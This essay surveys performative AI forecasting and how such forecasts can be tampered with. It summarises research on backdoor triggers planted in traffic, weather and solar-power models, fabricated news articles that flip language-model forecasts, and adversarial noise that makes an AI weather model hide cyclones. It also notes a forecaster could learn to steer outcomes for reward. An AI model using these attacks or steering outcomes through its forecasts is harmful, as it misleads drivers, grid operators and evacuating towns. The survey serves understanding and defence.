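# Detecting manipulated AI forecasts when predictions reshape the outcomes they target

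## Forecasts that change what they predict

When a big concert lets out, many of the drivers leaving the car park may be using the same navigation service. An accident has partly blocked the main road, and the service shows a small country road as the quickest way home. So many drivers take the country road that it jams, and the trip takes much longer than predicted. The forecast was reasonable for the traffic at the time, but it failed because drivers acted on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a case like this as one of its guiding examples.

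A performative forecast is one whose publication or use changes the outcome it predicts. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an act instead of describing one. For example, saying "I apologise" is itself an apology.

Let f be the published forecast, and let the response function m(f) be the average outcome when people receive f and act on it. We use an average because other things, such as a second accident or a wet road, also change the outcome from one evening to the next. In the simplest case, the response function is a straight line, m(f) = a + b·f. The slope b, called the feedback strength, is how far the average outcome moves when the published forecast moves by one unit.

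In an invented example, the drive along the country road takes m(f) = 45 − 0.5·f minutes when the forecast is f minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes attracts a crowd, and the drive takes 35. A forecast of 40 minutes puts most drivers off, and the drive takes 25. Here b is −0.5, so each minute added to the forecast shortens the drive by half a minute. Real response functions can be curved, so that b varies with the forecast, but a straight line is enough for most of the reasoning that follows.

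A forecast is self-negating when b is below zero, because it pushes the outcome away from itself, and self-fulfilling when b is above zero. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast, in which a bank's scoring model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the larger repayments can cause the default. If m(f) = 4 + 0.5·f, in percentage points, borrowers with a score of 8 per cent default 8 per cent of the time, but the same borrowers with a score of 20 per cent default 14 per cent of the time. A self-fulfilling forecast thus pulls the outcome towards itself, but the outcome need not match the forecast.

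Online recommendations work in the same direction. If a platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

Hospitals provide examples of both signs of b. Some use a model to predict which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge, and a high score can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will die. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a high score from such a model can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital's records then agree with the prediction, and nobody observes what continued treatment would have done. The sign of b depends on how people respond to the score. If doctors sent patients with high mortality scores to intensive care, the same model would produce self-negating forecasts.

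For some forecasts, b is zero or close to it. A published rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains tomorrow, but it may well change how many people get wet, so a forecast can be performative for one outcome and not for another. A forecast that nobody sees also has no effect. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events.

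### Forecasts and projections

Suppose a hospital model gives each of a hundred patients a 40 per cent chance of readmission. Nurses then phone the patients, sort out their medicines and arrange visits, and 25 are readmitted. If the 40 per cent was a forecast, meaning an estimate of what would happen with everyone's reactions included, it was fifteen percentage points too high. But it may have been exactly right as a projection of what would happen if nobody acted, in which case the fifteen-point difference is the effect of the nurses' work.

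Forecasts and projections need different checks. Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, whatever people did in the meantime. Checking a projection requires cases in which nobody acted, or a credible estimate of what would have happened if nobody had. Such cases are seldom a fair sample because, for example, nurses skip the patients who look well.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the same problem in political forecasting. A bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because a bad economy helps them win and then persists. That conditional forecast would be correct, but it would not answer the causal question of whether a Democratic victory harms the economy. A projection is also causal, because it concerns what would happen if people were made to do nothing, with all else as it is. Prediction markets cannot settle such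 questions because they can pay out only on observed events.

A forecaster can sometimes avoid this problem by predicting the outcome under each possible action. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict default separately for each interest rate it might charge. That could account for the rate's effect on default, but customers may also change their payment habits to improve their scores, and that problem is harder to fix.

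Many models in use fall between the two. When a hospital trains a model on its own records, the data include patients whom staff had already helped, so the resulting score describes neither full care nor no care. The ambiguity also lets a publisher whose forecast missed say afterwards that it was a projection and that the warning worked. No one can refute this from the outcome alone, so the publisher has to fix the label before the outcome is known.

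### From Morgenstern to machine learning

In the 1920s, many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, thought this was hopeless. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises the argument of his 1928 habilitation thesis. A forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the quantity being forecast, so the forecast defeats itself. Morgenstern held that this problem set social events apart from natural ones, and that theory and statistics alone could not overcome it.

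A forecast that changes the outcome can still be right, because the forecaster might allow for the change in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in the same year, showed that under mild conditions at least one forecast equals the outcome it brings about. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

Economists took this up, while researchers in statistics and machine learning kept assuming that a fixed process generates the data, whatever a model predicts. In a 2020 paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed process with a "distribution map", which assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. They capped how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters, using a number called the sensitivity, which plays the same role as the size of b in the straight-line case. This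 let them state when repeated retraining converges.

Morgenstern had in mind one central forecast about a whole economy. In the new setting, a lender or a hospital issues thousands of individual predictions, and each may change the behaviour of the person it concerns. The inputs can change as well as the outcomes, as when loan applicants rearrange their finances. Sometimes the system is meant to change the outcome. Some school districts in the United States predict each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can help those with low scores, and they hope the low predictions turn out to be wrong.

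### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

Those models each do one narrow job, but in the past two years companies have also built AI systems that forecast almost any question someone can put into words, from elections to car deliveries. Such a system usually runs one or more language models inside software that searches for news, splits the question into parts and combines several estimates. The human benchmark is the "superforecaster", psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for a small group of people with unusually good forecasting records.

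Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and the others included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

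*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. A forecaster who answers every question with 50 per cent scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100, so both superforecasters and the best AI systems are still closer to guessing than to perfection.

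The human figure calls for caution because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison more strongly, noting that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams that discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but its objection has merit.

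Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat the market prices they are given. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found in August that no forecaster on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price it received, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median had not either. If a system relies on a market price, whatever moved that price will also affect its forecast.

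Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the stale baseline by having people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions and hid the professionals' answers so that the bots could not copy them. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that the professionals won the summer round by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

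The separate Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots on one leaderboard. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, bots held first place and five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likens these results to exhibition matches. Each season has only about fifty questions, according to Alexander in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck plays a large part. FutureEval is the better evidence, and it supports rough parity.

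All these contests measure skill where the feedback strength is close to zero. A bot's estimate of how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter has almost no effect on deliveries. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same systems would do if ministries or trading desks acted on their answers. There are early signs that questions about actions are harder for them. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

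There is little documented use of AI forecasts in public policy. The clearest public example comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists outside government who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, but publishing a forecast falls well short of basing a decision on it. Alexander remarks that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously at all. One reason, according to De Neufville, is that a decision maker cannot tell what to do from a single probability.

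AI may change this by making forecasts cheaper and faster. A team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can work through a question in half an hour and then go on to a hundred variations of it. If many institutions consult the same few systems, those systems' forecasts will have the authority and reach that Morgenstern had in mind, and anyone who wants to change an outcome will have a reason to tamper with them.

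The usual safeguard against tampering is to wait and compare forecasts with outcomes. In the loan example, suppose someone tampers with the model so that borrowers who should score 8 per cent score 20, and the higher scores raise their default rate from 8 per cent to 14. An auditor would find a gap of six points, although the tampering moved the scores by twelve. The navigation service's forecast after the concert missed by fifteen minutes even though nobody had tampered with it. When a forecast affects the outcome, the gap between them may not show whether someone tampered with the forecast, or by how much.

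## What counts as a manipulated forecast, and how AI forecasters are attacked

A manipulated forecast is one that someone has changed, to serve an aim, from what the untampered system would have published. If f₀ is the untampered forecast and f is the published one, the size of the manipulation is f − f₀. For the borrowers whose score rose from 8 to 20 per cent, it is 12 percentage points. The definition doesn't depend on the outcome, because a manipulated forecast can turn out to be right and an untampered one can be badly wrong.

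### Hard cases

Honest errors are the easiest cases to classify. If a river gauge silts up and a flood model therefore predicts too low a level, the forecast is wrong but not manipulated, because nobody altered it for a purpose.

A method can also be openly biased in one direction. Suppose a water agency publishes the level it expects a river to exceed only one time in ten, and explains this on every chart. The river will usually stay below the published level, as the agency intended, and f equals f₀. A model that a contractor secretly biased from the start is harder to judge, because no clean version ever existed. The sensible baseline is then the system as its publisher describes it. If the publisher has never described its method, outsiders have nothing to compare the forecast with.

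Suppose a flood model gives a town a 30 per cent chance of flooding, and an official announces 70 per cent because few people evacuate at 30 per cent. This is manipulation, even if it saves lives. Whether the official was right is a separate question, which depends partly on how many people will ignore the next warning if the town stays dry. The official could instead have published the 30 per cent and ordered an evacuation.

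A forecaster that anticipates the public's reaction may appear to be manipulating its forecast. On the country road, where the drive takes 45 − 0.5·f minutes, the navigation service might know that a forecast of 20 minutes will draw a crowd. It publishes 30 instead, and the drive takes 30. If the service normally allows for the crowd, then 30 is f₀ and there is no manipulation. But if it publishes 40 because residents of the country road have paid it to keep traffic away, the extra ten minutes are manipulation. A forecaster can also learn to steer outcomes because its rewards favour doing so, even if nobody has hacked it.

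In practice, investigators usually can't observe f₀ directly. To recover it, they need to rerun the forecast with a clean copy of the model and the original inputs.

### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can change a forecast at any stage, from the training data to the published figure.

| What the attacker alters | What the attacker needs | What trace is left |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to change or supply records before training | Differences from the original records, if someone kept them |
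| The model itself | Control of the training, or a chance to replace the model file | A file that differs from the approved one, or no visible difference if the attacker supplied the only version |
| Live inputs | Control of some sensors or a data feed, and for the subtlest changes a copy of the model | Stored readings that disagree with other instruments |
| Sources that a language model reads | The ability to publish text that the system will find | The articles, and the system's log of what it retrieved |
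| The number after the model has produced it | Permission, or a stolen password, to edit the result | A mismatch between the model's log and the published figure |

The last route, used in the exaggerated flood warning, requires no knowledge of machine learning. Live inputs can be nearly as easy to tamper with. A driver can report a traffic jam that does not exist, and a trader can push up a market price that forecasting systems copy. The traces help only if the operator keeps logs and original data where the attacker cannot edit them.

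### Backdoors in forecasting models

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model forecasts normally. A backdoor attack usually combines two of these routes. The attacker first corrupts the training so that the model links the trigger to a false forecast, and later inserts the trigger into the live inputs to produce that forecast.

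Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, were the first to do this to models that forecast several linked series at once, such as the flows past many traffic sensors. They altered 3 per cent of the time points and 30 per cent of the variables in five datasets covering road traffic, weather and an electricity transformer. They trained three kinds of model to predict twelve steps ahead and measured the gap between the forecasts and the attacker's false future when the trigger was present. The average gap was 44 to 84 per cent smaller than for cleanly trained models.

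On one of the traffic datasets, the attacked models missed the attacker's target by 17.5 on average, close to their error of 18.2 when predicting real traffic from clean inputs. Cleanly trained models missed real traffic by 17.3, so an operator watching accuracy would have seen only a slight decline. Much of the effect came from corrupting the training data at all, since even randomly drawn triggers reduced the average distance from the attacker's target to 22.0, compared with 35.6 for cleanly trained models.

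Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, extended the attack from 12 steps to 720, which is thirty days of hourly readings. Most of their evidence is for 96 steps, which they tested on 42 combinations of datasets and models. On average, their forecasts missed the attacker's target by 57 per cent less than BackTime's did, while error on clean inputs rose by less than 1 per cent. The attack also worked at 720 steps, but they tested that length with only one dataset and one model. BadTime requires more of the attacker, who has to run the training on the victim's behalf and later tamper with a few sensors or a data feed. A BackTime attacker only has to get altered data into the training set and the trigger into the inputs.

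In both attacks the false pattern comes at the start of the forecast. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can delay the pattern by a different amount for each variable. In their example, an attacker plants a trigger at about six in the evening so that the system predicts false jams on the main road an hour later, and at other times on the side roads and the streets around metro stations. Drivers who diverted would then get in each other's way. On weather data, forecasts under their attack missed the attacker's target by an average of 3.5, against 23.2 under BackTime. On one traffic dataset the figures were 17.2 and 22.0.

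The traffic scenario is performative because the attacker wants the false forecast to change real traffic. However, the experiments used recorded traffic, which could not respond to the forecast. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can control the forecast, but not how doing so would affect traffic on the roads.

The newest results confirm that such attacks can be very reliable. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, ran four published attacks on six model designs and five datasets. Before they applied a defence, the attack's success rate was up to 0.998 higher with the trigger than without it, out of a possible 1.

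### Damage to a power network

All these studies score an attack by how closely the forecast matches a shape the attacker chose in advance. A real attacker would care more about what people do with the forecast. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) instead judges backdoors by how much they harm the operation of a local power network.

Operators of such networks use forecasts of solar power and similar sources to control voltage, charge batteries and schedule electric car charging. Chen and colleagues simulated three such tasks on four standard test networks. In each run, software chose the best plan for the forecast. The researchers then applied that plan to the actual conditions and compared the result with the best possible under perfect foresight.

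On the most complex task, which included car charging, plans based on a clean model cost about 3 per cent more than the ideal. The excess was 17 per cent with BackTime and 20 per cent with BadTime. The team's own backdoor, designed to raise costs, brought it to 28 per cent. This backdoor changed the forecast less than BackTime did but raised costs more, because it put the false values in the hours when the network was most sensitive to them. Ranking the attacks by the size of f − f₀ would therefore give a different order from ranking them by cost.

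In one case the researchers followed in detail, the attacked model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries charged too little in advance. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back car charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not cut charging, the software found no workable plan. The effects on voltage were milder. The voltage equipment kept its normal settings in that case, and across the four networks the rate of voltage violations on this task rose from 0.14 to 0.48 per cent.

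On clean inputs, the backdoored model's average error was 4 to 16 per cent higher than a clean model's, depending on the network. An operator who had a clean model for comparison might notice an increase at the upper end of that range.

Claims that these backdoors are hard to detect deserve some suspicion. The usual test is an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ. A detector that only guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Lin and colleagues reported scores between 0.50 and 0.65 for BackTime. When Xiang and colleagues tested BackTime on three electricity datasets, the detectors scored 0.60 to 0.80, and Chen and colleagues got 0.66 and 0.73. Xiang's and Chen's teams each found their own attack harder to detect than BackTime. Simple physical checks also helped, since BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced data in which solar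 panels generated power at night.

### Planted news articles

The language-model forecasters that now rival superforecasters can also be attacked through the news they search before they answer. An attacker who can publish articles may be able to change their forecasts without accessing the model or knowing which one it is.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested the effect of fabricated news articles on AI forecasts, using 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. They built three forecasters on small open models and gave them a collection of 17.4 million news articles. Each forecaster could retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected before the forecast date. The forecaster rated the articles for relevance, summarised the most relevant ones and took the median of five estimates. Lu and Zhang then added fabricated articles of 350 to 500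 words. A language model wrote these articles to support one answer without mentioning the question.

For one of the three forecasters, planting one article favouring "yes" per question moved 56 per cent of the forecasts that were originally below 50 per cent to above it. The share was 74 per cent with five such articles and 89 per cent with ten.

Some of those flips would have happened anyway. When Lu and Zhang ran the same clean forecaster twice, 12 per cent of its answers crossed the 50 per cent line by chance, so f₀ for such a system is a range of values. Adding five balanced articles flipped 30 per cent of forecasts upwards, and adding five slanted ones flipped 44 percentage points more. Lu and Zhang made no such comparison for a single article, so the 56 per cent overstates the effect of its slant by an unknown amount. One article raised the probability by an average of 13 percentage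 points, and the clean forecasts averaged 49 per cent, which suggests that many needed only a small rise to flip.

In one of the larger shifts, five fabricated reports of trouble with the reserves of Tether, a cryptocurrency company, raised the forecaster's probability that it would become insolvent in 2025 from 15 to 95 per cent. The average shift was about 21 points whether the articles carried the label of a major news agency or an obscure website. Stricter filtering made matters worse because it removed genuine articles faster than planted ones, which the attacker had written to be relevant.

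The attacks towards "no" could even improve accuracy. Lu and Zhang measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Five articles pushing towards "no" improved one forecaster's score from 0.250 to 0.217 and another's from 0.184 to 0.177. Only 15 per cent of the questions resolved "yes", and the forecasters had overestimated the chance of "yes" before the attack, so the tampering happened to correct a bias. Anyone comparing these forecasts with outcomes would have concluded that the system was improving. The questions were already settled, so the forecasts could not affect the answers.

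Genuine news can mislead a forecaster as badly as planted articles can. Without any planted articles, the system got a question wrong after finding real coverage of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump. An honest error like this differs from manipulation in who published the article and why, which the forecast does not show.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the best systems. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent every time gets a Brier score of 0.250, while market prices on the same questions scored 0.074. More capable models may be more sceptical of a lone report. However, Lu and Zhang cite an earlier test in which fake news pages misled more advanced research agents, though it covered only five cases. Lu and Zhang placed their articles directly in the collection, whereas a real attacker would have to get them onto the web and into the system's search results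 in time. Each of the three simple defences they tried had an easy workaround.

### Weather as a control case

Weather models provide a useful comparison because b is zero for a storm.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. They made tiny changes to the weather data the model starts from, two days before the target date, for 100 populous places around the world. They needed to add noise equal to about 0.08 per cent of the normal uncertainty in those data to turn an ordinary forecast into one of extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05 per cent for extreme rain. With 0.25 per cent, they could add 111 kilometres an hour to the predicted wind.

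The attacks could also hide real disasters. In a rerun of the forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered version showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and fading before landfall. In another rerun, the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina no longer led to New Orleans. An attempt to erase the European heat wave of 2006 went too far, and the model predicted summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which any meteorologist would question.

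The attack requires the model's internal parameters, which developers of leading weather models have generally published, and influence comparable to controlling one of roughly a hundred satellites. Even a statistical test with perfect knowledge of the normal noise would have caught it only about 3 per cent of the time. But the researchers altered the starting data after readings from many instruments had been merged. A real attacker would have to get false readings through that merging step and keep up the deception as the weather service issued new forecasts.

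Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, found a similar weakness in another model, FourCastNet. They made its forecast for the next day resemble a temperature map for five days ahead, and could still distort the forecast when they changed only the temperature data or only the data for South America. They also assumed full access to the model. They cite a 2014 breach at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which briefly disrupted its satellite images, as a sign that attackers can reach weather data. *FABLE* (2025) describes another localised attack of this kind.

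Suppose the untampered forecast is 20 millimetres of rain and an attacker raises it to 220. If 20 millimetres fall, the observed error (the outcome minus the published forecast) is −200, which anyone with a rain gauge can calculate. This error equals the whole manipulation with its sign reversed, because the forecast doesn't affect the rainfall. With the loan scores, the default rate moved with the forecast and hid half of the manipulation.

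A missed forecast doesn't prove tampering, because untampered forecasts of extreme weather also fail. An attacker who strikes once leaves a single bad day in a long and otherwise good record. A weather service could check sooner by running a traditional physics-based model whenever the AI model predicts something extreme, but Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attack that hides a storm would never trigger that check. The error would become obvious when the storm arrived, too late for evacuation.

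## When a published forecast can come true

When people react to a forecast, it can come true only if it is a fixed point, so that m(f) = f.

If the response function is the straight line m(f) = a + b·f, the fixed point is a/(1 − b), as long as b is not 1. The fixed point is 30 minutes for the country road, where a = 45 and b = −0.5, and 8 per cent for the loan applicants, where a = 4 and b = 0.5.

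### The 1954 answer to Morgenstern

Few real response functions are straight lines, so a full reply to Morgenstern had to cover curved ones. Grunberg and Modigliani gave such a reply for a commodity's price in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Suppliers base their expectations partly on the published price forecast, and their decisions then move the price. Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one.

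Both papers show that m(f) has at least one fixed point if the outcome has a lower and an upper limit and m(f) is continuous (it has no sudden jumps).

The proof for a single number uses the difference m(f) − f, where the forecast f is a probability between 0 and 1. At f = 0 the difference is zero or positive, because no outcome can be below 0. At f = 1 it is zero or negative, because no outcome can be above 1. If m is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some f by the intermediate value theorem, and at that point m(f) = f. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing exercise. An unbroken line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, staying inside the square, must touch the rising diagonal.

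Many forecasts consist of several numbers, such as the travel times on all the roads in a city. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers these forecasts, guarantees that any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded set without holes or dents into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Traffic engineers look for such a point when they want route guidance to stay correct once drivers follow it.

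Whether a forecast can come true also depends on the limits on the outcome. If prices had no upper limit and every forecast led to a price one dollar higher than predicted, so that m(f) = f + 1, no forecast would come true.

Palacio-Vera (2023) reports in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is the ordinary one of making a correct private prediction. This conclusion goes further than their proof. Their theorem refutes Morgenstern's view that a public forecast must defeat itself, but it doesn't provide a way to find the correct public forecast or establish whether there is only one.

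### Policies that switch on at a threshold

Suppose a health ministry imposes restrictions whenever the published risk of overloaded hospitals is 0.5 or higher. If the forecast is below 0.5, there are no restrictions and the true risk is 0.8. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, the restrictions lower the true risk to 0.2. No forecast can come true, and even the closest one, 0.5, misses by 0.3.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a starker example about Covid-19. In it, social distancing always prevents a wave of infections and inaction always brings one, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. A forecaster can still be right about each policy by publishing separate forecasts, in this case 0.8 without restrictions and 0.2 with them.

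Thresholds are common in practice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's view that social reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating prediction.

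Henshel's objection is strongest when a single authority follows one exact rule. Most crowds contain people with many different thresholds, so their average response is much smoother than any one person's. Uncertainty about a single threshold also smooths the average response. Suppose the ministry's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then m(f) falls linearly from 0.8 to 0.2 over that range, and a forecast of 0.5 is right on average, although the risk in any one week is either 0.8 or 0.2.

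A forecaster could easily miss that fixed point. The slope there is −3, so small errors grow. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.49 and then always publishes the average risk that followed the previous forecast. The next forecasts are 0.53, 0.41 and 0.77, and after that they alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely.

### What randomising can repair

A forecaster who faces the exact threshold could toss a coin each week and publish either 0.49 or 0.51. The ministry then acts in half the weeks, and the average forecast and the average risk are both 0.50.

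Whether this counts as success depends on how an auditor checks calibration, the property that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. If the auditor pools all the weeks, the average forecast exactly matches the share of weeks in which hospitals overload. The match disappears when the auditor checks the two forecasts separately, because hospitals overload in 80 per cent of the weeks with a forecast of 0.49 and in 20 per cent of the weeks with a forecast of 0.51.

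In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) studied the worst case, in which an opponent sees each forecast and makes the event happen only if the forecast is below 50 per cent. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. But a forecaster who alternates between 49.99 and 50.01 per cent will see the event on half the days, and will pass a check that pools nearly equal forecasts. Foster and Hart called this looser standard smooth calibration, and proved that a forecaster can meet it against any opponent without randomising. Strict calibration is possible only if the forecaster randomises and the opponent acts before seeing the forecast, so it is little help to a ministry that wants to act on the forecast.

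Randomising can also leave people at greater risk than publishing an inaccurate forecast would. In the hospital example, a coin flip determines whether the ministry protects people, and the average risk is 0.5. If the forecaster published 0.51 every week, each forecast would be wrong by 0.31, but the risk would be only 0.2.

Perdomo shows that a calibrated forecast may be of little use. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 per cent, and one point below for higher ones, so no single forecast matches the actual chance. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a number very slightly above it can still pass, to any precision the auditor wants, every calibration check that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. But the event then has a roughly even chance of happening each time, and the average squared error is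 about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Always forecasting zero would be off by one percentage point, but its average squared error would be only 0.01 because the event would happen just 1 per cent of the time.

### A bank run with three forecasts that come true

With self-fulfilling forecasts, the difficulty can be that too many forecasts come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A similar curve is easier to work with:

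m(f) = 0.05 + 0.9·(3f² − 2f³)

The chance of a run is 5 per cent if the newspaper puts the risk at zero and 95 per cent if it says a run is certain. The curve is steepest in the middle, where a small change in the forecast sways the most depositors. At f = 0.5 the bracket equals 0.5, so m(f) = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, and f = 0.5 is a fixed point. The other two fixed points are at about 0.06 and 0.94.

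To see how they differ, suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and each month publishes the share that suffered runs the month before. Starting from 0.45, its forecasts go to 0.43, 0.41, 0.38 and on down to 0.06. Starting from 0.55, they go to 0.57, 0.59, 0.62 and on up to 0.94. The outer fixed points are stable, because forecasts that start near them move closer. The slope of m(f) there is 0.3, so each round cuts a small error to about 30 per cent of its size. At the middle point the slope is 1.35, so each round enlarges a small error by about a third. (Research on retraining uses "stable" more loosely, for any model that retraining would leave unchanged, and by that definition the middle point is stable too.)

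Now suppose the untampered system would publish 0.06, but a trader who has bet against the banks gets it to publish 0.94. Out of a hundred banks, about 94 now suffer runs instead of about 6. The manipulation raises both the forecast and the rate of runs by 88 percentage points, so the average observed error is zero. Comparing the forecasts with what happened would therefore not reveal the manipulation. The Brier score wouldn't reveal it either, because it averages about 0.056 for both forecasts.

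Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a forecaster who publishes one still believes the number once it is public. The trader's 0.94 is honest by that standard, since publishing it set off the runs and the trader now expects them. But the trader chose 0.94 for profit when 0.06 would also have come true, and readers can't know that. Oesterheld and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that one could try to use such a system only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

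A forecast can therefore be self-consistent, meaning that m(f) = f, without being honest in the everyday sense, harmless or the only one possible. The hospital model may be self-consistent because its high mortality scores lead doctors to withdraw treatment and the patients then die. When several fixed points exist, a publisher that chooses between them is choosing which outcome to bring about. It can at least announce in advance how it will choose, for example by always taking the lowest risk, so that outsiders can check whether it followed that rule.

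This opportunity exists only for some response functions. A continuous m(f) can have more than one fixed point only if its slope reaches 1 somewhere. If the forecast is self-negating throughout, as on the country road, m(f) slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once, so any other forecast a manipulator publishes will not come true.

### When nobody knows the response function

All these examples assume that the forecaster knows m(f). Palacio-Vera objects that to find the fixed point, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. In his own model, this is less of a problem when many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, because a correct forecast is then possible even if the forecaster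 does not know how far people believe it. In a bank run, where people do what they expect others to do, the forecaster's credibility becomes decisive.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that uncertainty about the response can also lead a forecaster with no hidden aim away from the fixed point. In an invented example based on the paper's model, a central bank has an inflation target of 2 per cent, and inflation will be 6 per cent if it does nothing. Its staff think the bank is equally likely to ignore their forecast or to cut inflation by two points for each point by which the forecast exceeds the target. On average m(f) = 8 − f, so the fixed point is 4 per cent. If the staff publish 4, inflation will be either 6 or 2, and the average squared error is 4. If they publish 3.6, inflation will be either 6 or 2.8, and the average squared error is 3.2. Staff who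 want the smallest average squared error will publish 3.6, and inflation will average 4.4.

A persistent bias is weak evidence of tampering when policy responds to the forecast in ways nobody can fully predict. Inflation forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve have been biased for long periods, and the direction of the bias has changed over time. Around 1990, actual inflation rose roughly one for one with the forecasts, but by the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu think feedback could help explain this, but they don't rule out other causes.

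Forecasters can learn something about m(f) by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes. For a single probability with a continuous response, they can publish 0.5, see whether the average outcome is higher or lower, and keep the half of the range that must contain a fixed point. Ten such steps, each publishing the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow its width to about 0.001. But each step needs enough cases to estimate an average, and people act on the trial forecasts in the meantime.

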